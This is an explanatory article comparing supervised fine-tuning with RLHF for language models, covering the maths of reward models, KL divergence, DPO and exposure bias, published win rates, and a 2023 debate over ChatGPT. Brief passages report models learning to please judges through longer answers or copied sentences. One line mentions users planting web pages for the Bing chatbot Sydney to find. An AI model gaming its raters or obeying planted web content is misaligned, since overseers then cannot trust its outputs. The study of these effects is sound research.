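# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback improves on supervised fine-tuning on human dialogue

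## What changes when RLHF replaces imitation of human answers?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about Germany and Italy.

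Two later kinds of training turn the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token, and in the classic case people wrote those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it using a score meant to approximate human judgement. RLHF normally follows SFT. People usually prefer a model trained with both to one trained with SFT alone, but the reason is hard to identify because RLHF changes several things at once.

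### One prompt under SFT

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is going on his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never really dated. The post is the prompt, x. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and do. That summary is the demonstration, y, which the model learns to imitate.

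The model reads the post and gives probabilities for the first token of the summary. The training program looks up the probability of "First", the token the man actually used, and records minus its logarithm. Then the model gets the post plus "First", whatever it would have written itself, and predicts the next token. This goes on to the end of the summary, and the loss is the sum:

L(x, y) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

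Here π is the policy, the usual term for the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Prompt tokens normally add nothing, because the model is meant to learn to answer users' questions, not write them. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss across all the demonstrations.

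In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the target is whatever the person wrote, good or bad. If one man's summary doesn't make clear that this is the first date of his life, SFT teaches the model to leave that unclear too. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" points out that this loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to give probability to poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

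In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found evidence of the gap between likelihood and quality. They ran SFT for 16 passes over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving and the model began to overfit, but further passes still raised people's ratings of its answers.

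### The same prompt under RLHF

RLHF starts from the SFT model and samples several summaries of the beach post from it. One summary from Stiennon and colleagues' SFT model begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and omits that the date is his first. A paid labeller sees two summaries side by side and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

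These choices train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt with a complete answer and returns one number. Developers usually make it from a copy of the SFT model by replacing the last layer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

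where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with y⁺ the answer people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

The formula assumes that each answer has one underlying quality, which people perceive with some noise. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, but they still use it, as nearly everyone does. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

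Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring summaries more likely and those of low-scoring ones less likely. (The early papers used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which takes limited steps.) The aim is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π

Here E stands for an average and π₀ is the fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. No person takes part in this loop, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

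After RLHF, the model's summary of the beach post begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". It gets right the detail that the man's own summary left vague, and nobody wrote that sentence for the model to copy. This is only one example, chosen for being short.

### Whose text the average runs over

The difference between the two objectives becomes sharper with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its value depends on the order of the two. With P as the target and Q as the model:

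forward KL: KL(P ‖ Q) = E[log P(y) − log Q(y)], with y drawn from P

reverse KL: KL(Q ‖ P) = E[log Q(y) − log P(y)], with y drawn from Q

Forward KL averages over samples from the target, and it is large when the model assigns low probability to that text. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples instead, so it is large when the model writes text that is unlikely under the target.

Lambert shows that SFT minimises the forward kind. Let h be the distribution of human answers. Then

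KL(h ‖ π) = E[log h(y | x)] − E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from h

The forward KL from human text to the model equals the average SFT loss minus the entropy of human text. That entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the SFT loss is the same as lowering the forward KL. The average is taken over what people wrote.

For RLHF the derivation takes one more step. The policy that maximises J has a known form:

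q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference model and tilt it towards answers with high scores. Suppose that the SFT model writes summary A 90% of the time and summary B 10%, and that B scores two points higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes B about 45% of the time, and with β = 0.5 about 86%. An answer that the reference model could never write stays at zero whatever its score. Putting q back into the objective gives, for each prompt,

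J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

and since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, maximising J means minimising the reverse KL to q. This average runs over the model's own answers. If the SFT model has a bad habit that appears in no demonstration, the SFT loss registers it only indirectly, through the probability that the habit takes away from human answers. Under RLHF the habit turns up in the samples and gets a score. The weakness runs the other way as well: a splendid answer that the policy never happens to write has no effect on its training.

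Replacing imitation with RLHF changes both the direction of the KL divergence, from forward to reverse, and the target, from human text (h) to a tilted version of the model's own text (q). RLHF still uses human data. Swamy and colleagues note that fitting the reward model is itself a forward-KL problem, over people's choices instead of their prose.

### DPO, and online against offline training

The formula for q also allows a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). In a Bradley-Terry comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training:

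−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to widen the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. It updates the policy most on pairs where the policy ranks the rejected answer higher.

DPO in this form is offline preference training because it trains on a fixed set of compared answers. RLHF with PPO is online because it generates and scores new answers during training. Researchers call answers from the current model on-policy, and answers from people, other models or earlier versions off-policy. If the pairs for DPO came from the SFT model, they are on-policy at the first step and become more off-policy as training changes the model. Stiennon and colleagues call their human-data collection "offline" because the labels arrived in large batches, but their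 model trained on fresh samples throughout, so its training was online in the sense used here.

### Several changes, one comparison

Going from SFT on human answers to full RLHF changes at least the following:

- People write the answers in SFT, and the model writes them in RLHF.
- In SFT the model predicts each token after a human-written beginning. In RLHF it continues from its own words, as it must in use.
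- SFT uses only answers that someone put forward as good. RLHF also uses bad ones, and pushes their probability down.
- The signal in SFT is a text to copy, whereas in RLHF it is a judgement on a text that already exists.

Suppose labellers prefer the RLHF summary of the beach post. The SFT model may have drifted once it had to continue its own sentence. It may only have needed practice on the kind of summary it already writes, or needed summaries without the key fact to be marked down. Or the labellers may have been able to recognise a better summary than the poster had bothered to write. Any of these would explain the preference, so we can't tell from the preference alone which one is responsible. Their effects also need not be additive, because people can mark down the model's own bad answers only after it has written some.

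In the published comparisons, the SFT and RLHF models also differ in ways that have little to do with either method. Ouyang and colleagues took their SFT prompts from both labellers and users of OpenAI's interface, but took their reinforcement learning prompts only from users. The test prompts also came from users, so RLHF's training prompts may have matched them better. On the other hand, the team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score, so the "imitation only" baseline had already benefited from human comparisons. In the Reddit experiments, posters wrote the demonstrations, but the comparisons came from paid labellers whom the researchers had trained to share their own standard of a good summary. Some of the gain there could come from better-instructed humans.

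### Changing one thing at a time

A more useful approach is to fill in the ground between the two methods. SFT and basic reinforcement learning both change the model's weights in the direction of an average of

w(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where the second factor is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely, and w says how hard to push. (PPO adds refinements to this.) The methods differ in where y comes from and in what w is.

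| Method | Source of the answers | Weight w | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | People | 1 for every answer | Starting point |
| SFT on own answers | The model, sampled once | 1 for every answer | The author, and so the prefixes |
| SFT on filtered own answers | The model, sampled once | 1 if kept, 0 if dropped | A judgement |
| Repeated filtering | The latest model, each round | 1 if kept, 0 if dropped | Fresher answers |
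| Reinforcement learning | The current model, throughout | Score minus a baseline | Bad answers get a negative weight |

SFT on the model's own unfiltered answers changes the model very little on average, because it reinforces each answer in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Swamy and colleagues make the equivalent point that a reward of 1 for everything should not change a policy. A small sample, or one drawn with settings that favour likely tokens, will still change the model somewhat. Training on unfiltered answers is a good control because if filtered answers help and unfiltered ones do not, the improvement can be attributed to the filter.

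The filtered version is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. As Lambert describes it, the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, the reward model scores them, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the best ones. His companion code pairs each such run with one that trains on a random selection of the same answers.

The step from repeated filtering to reinforcement learning changes more than the table suggests. Bad answers start to count, the weights become graded instead of all-or-nothing, and the samples are fresher. DPO helps separate these effects indirectly, because it uses bad answers without needing fresh ones. So does SPIN, which treats the human answer as chosen and the model's own sample as rejected, with no judge. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple online variant of SPIN has the same expected update as plain SFT, so in that variant, using the model's unjudged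 answers as bad examples adds nothing.

Whoever writes an answer also writes every prefix of it, so none of these methods separates the effect of the answer's author from the effect of its prefixes. To separate them, an experimenter has to make the model continue from prefixes that someone else wrote and compare those continuations with the ones it writes from its own prefixes.

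## How large is the gain, and against what was it measured?

The figures people usually quote for the gain from RLHF date from 2020 to 2023. They compare RLHF models with human-written text, with pretrained models that had no fine-tuning, or with SFT models. Only a comparison with an SFT model measures what RLHF adds to imitation, and the size of that gain depends on how good the SFT model was.

### The founding comparisons

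In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had labellers compare each model's summary with the poster's own. Labellers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summary 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They preferred the summary from an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time.

Labellers also scored summaries out of seven. The larger RLHF model (6.7 billion parameters) got full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The SFT model therefore nearly matched the summaries it was trained to imitate, while the RLHF model did much better than them. The RLHF model's lead was clearest on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important content the summary included.

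A win over human text means less when the human text is poor. On a standard collection of news summaries, the same team's labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written reference summary. A supervised model called T5 also beat those references without RLHF, although it copied heavily from the articles.

In the best-known result, from InstructGPT in 2022, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But this GPT-3 was the pretrained model without fine-tuning, while InstructGPT had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with other baselines, on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. A win rate of 50% would be a tie.

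| Model | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 of the same size, given only the prompt | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | GPT-3 of the same size, given a few worked examples as well | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | SFT baseline | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | SFT baseline | 29.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | SFT baseline | 26.8 ± 2% |

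(FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions.)

The 73% win rate against the SFT baseline matters most for this topic. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a lead of about one point. Labellers still preferred the SFT model's answer more than a quarter of the time.

Some of those losses are probably noise in the judging, since OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Suppose one answer to every prompt really is better, and each labeller picks it with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p ≈ 0.84. On this assumption, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 84% of comparisons, and a model with a 73% win rate would be better on roughly five prompts in six. The assumption is crude, because some pairs are much easier to judge than others, and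 the 85% win rate over GPT-3 is already slightly above the maximum it implies. But noisy judging pulls every win rate towards 50%, so 73% probably understates how often the RLHF model was better by the labellers' own standard.

Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues at Anthropic used a different baseline in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It was a 52-billion-parameter model trained to respond as if every dialogue began with a fixed prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models. But the baseline had not been trained on a large set of human-written answers, so the result shows that RLHF beats good prompting but is little evidence about whether it beats imitating human-written answers.

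*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin, Stone and colleagues at Meta, 2023) plots reward-model scores for answers from the SFT model and successive RLHF versions, and the scores rise from version to version. This measure of quality is partly circular, because RLHF trains the model to raise such scores. The paper also offers an explanation for the gain. Annotators differ a lot in how well they write, and SFT copies them all. Even the best annotators' writing limits what the model can learn by copying, but people can still compare two answers even when both are better than anything they would have written. The team had also noticed that its SFT model's answers were often about as good as the annotators' own, and it moved effort from writing answers to comparing them. The explanation is plausible and comes from people who had paid for both kinds of data, but they did not run an experiment to isolate this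 effect.

### Length and the labellers' taste

RLHF models tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and longer answers have room for more content. To limit variation in length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, but their RLHF models still learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's win rate over the human summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. They estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size.

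The third of the gain that comes from length is a real improvement if readers want more of the post in the summary. But imitation could probably have delivered it too, since a developer can get longer summaries from an SFT model by asking for them or by training on longer demonstrations. The remaining two thirds of the gain are harder to discount.

The judges' taste is a more awkward problem, because RLHF trains a model to satisfy the same kind of judges who later evaluate it. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. The labellers rated the results highly, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their own labellers closely. Those labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so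 the labellers' verdicts in the 2020 experiments were a decent stand-in for the researchers'. These agreement rates don't establish whether the verdicts match what a Reddit reader would want.

Most of the judges of InstructGPT were contractors who had also supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in labellers who had produced none of that data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. This suggests that the result didn't depend on the original contractors' personal quirks, but it is weaker evidence against the influence of tastes that most contractors share, such as a liking for thorough-looking answers. The check also again compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 rather than with the SFT model.

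Some of the measures depended less on taste. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Style doesn't easily explain that difference, but this is also a comparison with a model that had no fine-tuning.

### How the choice of supervised data moves the result

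The FLAN and T0 models in the table and the supervised baseline all started from GPT-3 and learned by imitation, but from different data. The baseline learned from answers that labellers wrote to prompts like those of OpenAI's customers, while FLAN and T0 learned from academic tasks. The customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Labellers found that 46% of a large sample of prompts asked the model to generate text of some kind, and only 3.5% asked for classification.

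Training the supervised model on academic tasks instead of the labellers' demonstrations lowered its win rate against the baseline from 50% to 27% or 30%, a loss of 20 to 23 points. RLHF gained 23 points over the same baseline, so changing the imitation data had about as large an effect as adding RLHF. If the FLAN model had represented "supervised fine-tuning", RLHF's gain would have looked much larger.

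Feedback can also seem to help more than it does when the SFT stage uses answers from a weaker model. Sharma, Keh, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined a cheaper variant of RLHF in which a language model compares the answers instead of a person. Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge, and the feedback stage seemed to help a lot. But when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the SFT answers too, SFT alone did better than the existing pipelines with feedback. Nearly all the apparent gain from feedback had come from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write them. The gain also varied a good deal with the base model and the method of evaluation.

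This is strong evidence that a weak supervised baseline can produce most of an apparent gain. It doesn't show that imitating people is enough, though, because the good demonstrations came from GPT-4, which had itself been trained with RLHF. The model trained on them may have gained some of the benefits of RLHF indirectly.

### The argument over ChatGPT

The baseline also mattered in an argument in early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against the charge that it had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable. He argued, in part, that RLHF was not yet very important to profits because imitation learning worked nearly as well.

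Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused by this. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a sensation. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success.

Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users as an assistant, whereas earlier models were mainly for developers, that anyone could easily try it, and that people had failed to notice how good language models had become since GPT-3. The underlying models had also improved, which undercuts Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only real difference.

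Habryka called this the likely crux. He expected good supervised data to be much harder to produce and to give developers less control, for instance over whether the model said something controversial. Christiano answered that supervised data allows finer control over what the model does, but that supervised fine-tuning is worse. He agreed that RLHF gives better models but denied that the improvement was big enough to explain ChatGPT's reception.

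Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known to users as Sydney, then seemed to provide a test. It became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka took Sydney to be what a company gets when it uses the next best method after RLHF, and called the result economically unviable. But his account of Sydney's training came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who was guessing. Christiano's side, also relying on Gwern, replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, much worse than is possible with SFT on highly rated data. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka allowed that poor data might be the explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

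Sydney is weak evidence for either side. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it. It could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, which they could not do to ChatGPT. Given these differences, and others in their training data, comparing the two chatbots can't show which training method is better.

One participant in the thread guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers, but has a larger advantage in avoiding bad ones. Another pointed out that accuracy on ordinary test questions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave. Win rates have the same limitation, because a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss. If the guess is right, the 73% from 2022 could be a fair summary of ordinary use and still miss the part of the gain that companies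 cared about most.

### What text-davinci-002 had learned from

Christiano's best evidence for a modest gain came from two 2022 OpenAI models. He described text-davinci-002 as supervised and text-davinci-003 as trained with RLHF, and said that comparisons he had seen suggested "real but modest" effects. The strength of this evidence depends on what "supervised" meant for text-davinci-002, and outsiders misunderstood that for most of 2022.

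The confusion began with OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the January announcement of InstructGPT. It described RLHF at length and said that the InstructGPT models were now the default for developers, but a footnote added that the versions developers could use came from a "similar but slightly different training method". Many readers missed the footnote or its implication. One of them was Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose long post on the odd habits of text-davinci-002, such as its great confidence in very specific answers, had blamed RLHF for them in the title. Janus (2022) withdrew the attribution in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and apologised for helping to spread it.

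OpenAI's index of models for researchers, published in autumn 2022, cleared up part of the matter. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME: supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. (A much later forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (2025), accused the company of lying about this. One reply held that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and that the organisation did little to correct the mistake.)

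So text-davinci-002 was not trained only to imitate people. One participant in the thread under Christiano's post described it as fine-tuned on high-quality human-written examples, but that is only half of OpenAI's description. The other half is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which people, rather than a reward model, filter the samples. In this respect, text-davinci-002 does not fit the first row of the earlier table of methods.

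It's less clear which models wrote the samples. According to a comment under Janus's post, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, said that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from pretrained models. So "the model's own answers" is not quite accurate either, because other models wrote many or all of them. The commenter noted that Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been through RLHF, then text-davinci-002 was partly imitating RLHF models, and the odd habits that Janus described could have come from them. OpenAI's description also leaves out how much of the data came from people and how much from models.

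Since text-davinci-002 had already learned from highly rated samples, a small gap between it and text-davinci-003 would mean that PPO adds little after such training. It would not show that RLHF adds little to imitation of human answers, because some of the difference between human text and judged model text was already present in text-davinci-002. Christiano's claim about training on good dialogues may still be right. But if the good dialogues include top-rated ones that models wrote, his position is compatible with the view that most of the improvement came from people's judgements rather than their prose. Some researchers in a related discussion would have called repeated fine-tuning on the model's highest-rated outputs a kind of reinforcement learning, though others found that use of the term confusing.

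### Two models side by side

When text-davinci-003 came out in late November 2022, the data company Scale compared it with its predecessor in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result, but its numbers were mixed.

One task was to classify 250 restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and did about as well as text-davinci-002 had with them. So the older model could do the task but needed examples. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 had fallen in a similar way, from 85% to 71%, once GPT-3 got examples in its prompt.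 In both cases, part of the gain is the convenience of not having to write examples for the newer model.

The newer model, text-davinci-003, was also much better at rhyme and metre, and Scale showed cases where the older model ignored the request altogether. On summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions, Scale found the newer model's extra detail typically useful but its summaries wordy. Its outputs were about 65% longer for the same prompts. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale did not correct any of its judgements for length, so a reader who values brevity could judge the newer model worse from the same outputs.

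The two models may also differ in ways unrelated to PPO. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes text-davinci-002 as a descendant of code-davinci-002, a model whose training data included billions of lines of source code, and text-davinci-003 as an improved text-davinci-002 with PPO. By that description the two are fairly close, but OpenAI also said that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so two models trained by the same method might have had different training data.

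A developer who had worked with these models nearly every day for a year reported that the big improvement in quality came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and that the next improvement was much less clear. This fits Christiano's description of the gain from RLHF as "modest". But it doesn't show that SFT beats RLHF, because text-davinci-002 was built on a newer pretrained model than GPT-3, in addition to being fine-tuned on filtered samples.

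### Why the old numbers are hard to update

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison now, because OpenAI told developers in *GPT-4 API general availability* to stop using both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by January 4, 2024.

A new comparison on current models would also have to choose which training stages to compare, because the sequence has changed, as *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes. In 2022 and 2023 developers followed the three stages of InstructGPT. By 2024 the open recipes ran from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, while closed labs used many rounds of RLHF. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central. By 2026 developers were training many specialist models, then using several of them to teach a single student model on text the student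 had written itself.

The model after SFT is a sensible baseline in the three-stage pipeline, but in a 2026 recipe the model after the first SFT stage isn't meant to be used as is, and much of the later training rewards correct answers rather than human approval. A large gap between that early model and the finished one would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of human feedback. Lambert suggests that, roughly, SFT in modern training teaches format and the basis of following instructions, while preference training mainly changes style and brings a smaller improvement in capabilities. This is an experienced practitioner's summary, though, and he gives no win rate.

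## Does a model trained on human text go astray in its own text?

SFT trains a model to continue only text that people wrote, but in use the model must also continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model writes something no person would have written, it is continuing text unlike its training data and may be more likely to go wrong again.

RLHF trains the model on answers it samples itself, so it might also correct exposure bias. If that were the main source of RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning, human judgement would matter much less than it seems to, because the model would mostly have needed training in continuing its own text.

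### How one mistake can lead to many

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets many examples from the middle of the road and almost none from the edge. A small steering error takes it towards the edge, where it steers worse and so drifts further.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on this in 2010. Suppose the learner's error rate per step is e in the situations the expert encounters, and the task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by at most T²e, because the chance of making any mistake is at most Te and the first mistake can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*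 and point out that the loss does grow this fast on some problems.

For an answer of T = 100 tokens and an error rate of e = 1% per token, T²e is 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²e, which here means only that the whole answer could be wrong. If the model gets every token wrong after its first slip, the chance that it has slipped by token t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over 100 tokens gives about 37 errors on average. A model that recovers at once has the same 1% chance of error at every token, so it makes one error on average.

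Real models presumably lie in between. The middle column below is for a model that has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each token after a mistake, so recovery takes about five tokens on average.

| Length of answer | Errors if it never recovers | Errors with a one-in-five chance of recovery | Errors if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 tokens | 37 | 4.6 | 1 |
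| 1,000 tokens | 901 | 48 | 10 |

Even slow recovery makes a big difference. Lengthening the text from 10 tokens to 100 multiplies the errors by about 70 if the model never recovers, but only by about 15 with the one-in-five chance of recovery. Beyond 100 tokens, the errors in the middle column grow roughly in proportion to length.

However, all three models have the same 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of writing a 100-token answer without a mistake, because that chance doesn't depend on what happens after the first mistake. If one wrong token ruins the answer, as it can in a computer program, recovering afterwards doesn't help.

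Ross and Bagnell's worst case can occur outside driving too. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. His formula applies to a model that has to write alternating 0s and 1s by looking at its last digit. After one mistake, every later digit is wrong until a second mistake corrects the sequence. With the same 1% error rate and 100 digits, the formula gives about 29 errors.

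Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then performs the task itself. The expert marks what to do in each situation the learner got into. The learner then trains again on all the data collected so far, including these corrections, and the cycle repeats.

The bound then becomes uTe, where e is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

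Applying DAgger to a chatbot would require a person to read the model's half-written answer at every position and supply the right next token, so a 100-token answer would take 100 corrections. Like DAgger, RLHF trains the model on text it wrote itself, but it gives one score for the finished answer and never shows the model what it should have written instead.

### What models do after a mistake

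If errors compound in text as they do in driving, a model's writing should get worse the longer it continues from its own words. Tianxing He and colleagues tested this in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) on models trained by ordinary next-token prediction. They compared the quality, diversity and consistency of what the models wrote after human-written prefixes and after their own, and also had people judge the text. Self-written prefixes made the output somewhat worse, but the decline was limited and did not grow as the prefix got longer. The models also showed some ability to recover from distorted prefixes, which the researchers suspect offset the harm.

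A loss that stays the same as the text gets longer is consistent with a model that recovers from its mistakes, rather than one that drifts further from human text. These were 2019 models, much weaker than current ones, but it would be surprising if larger models were worse at recovering.

Some researchers dispute that exposure bias is a minor problem. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) mentions He's result but contrasts it with three papers, from 2019 to 2022, that attribute poor text to exposure bias. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model can lose a little quality at every token, without the loss growing, and still write noticeably worse text than a person would.

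Repetition looks more like real compounding. Once a model has repeated a phrase, it tends to give each further repetition a higher probability than the last, until it gets stuck in a loop. Similarly, giving a wrong answer may lead a model to defend it with a false claim, even though the model can often identify that claim as false when given it alone.

The mismatch between human and self-written prefixes may not be what causes a model to repeat itself or keep supporting its earlier claims. Human text contains lists and refrains, so a phrase that has already appeared twice is more likely to appear again, and people who assert something usually go on to support it. A model could therefore learn both habits by imitating people accurately. In that case, even perfect training to match human text would not remove them, and the model would need a signal that the result is bad.

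### Words that stay on the page

Swamy and colleagues raise a more basic objection to applying the driving argument to text. A car that has drifted can return to the middle of the road and be exactly where it would have been without the error, but a language model can only append tokens, so a wrong sentence stays in the answer. They therefore doubt that learning to recover from mistakes can be the main benefit of training a model on its own text, at least when the model cannot delete what it has written.

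In terms of DAgger's bound, the objection is that u may be large, and its size depends on the mistake and on who judges the result. The SFT summary of the beach post left out that the date was the man's first. The model could still have mentioned this in its next sentence, with almost no harm to the summary. If it had begun by wrongly giving the man's age as 30, a later correction would have made the summary accurate but clumsy, and a labeller would probably have marked it down. In a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, a model can notice a slip and redo the step, which only adds a few tokens.

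So a model that can only append text can still recover from a mistake, but recovery is less useful in a short, polished answer than in driving. Practice on its own text can also teach a model to avoid its typical first mistakes, which doesn't require deleting anything. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which interactive versions of supervised fine-tuning beat the plain version, so they doubt the standard explanation, not whether this kind of training works.

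### When imitation escapes the length penalty

Another weakness of the T² bound is that it starts from an average error rate, which doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An error rate of 1% over 100-token answers could mean one wrong token in every answer, or one entirely wrong answer in a hundred and no errors in the rest.

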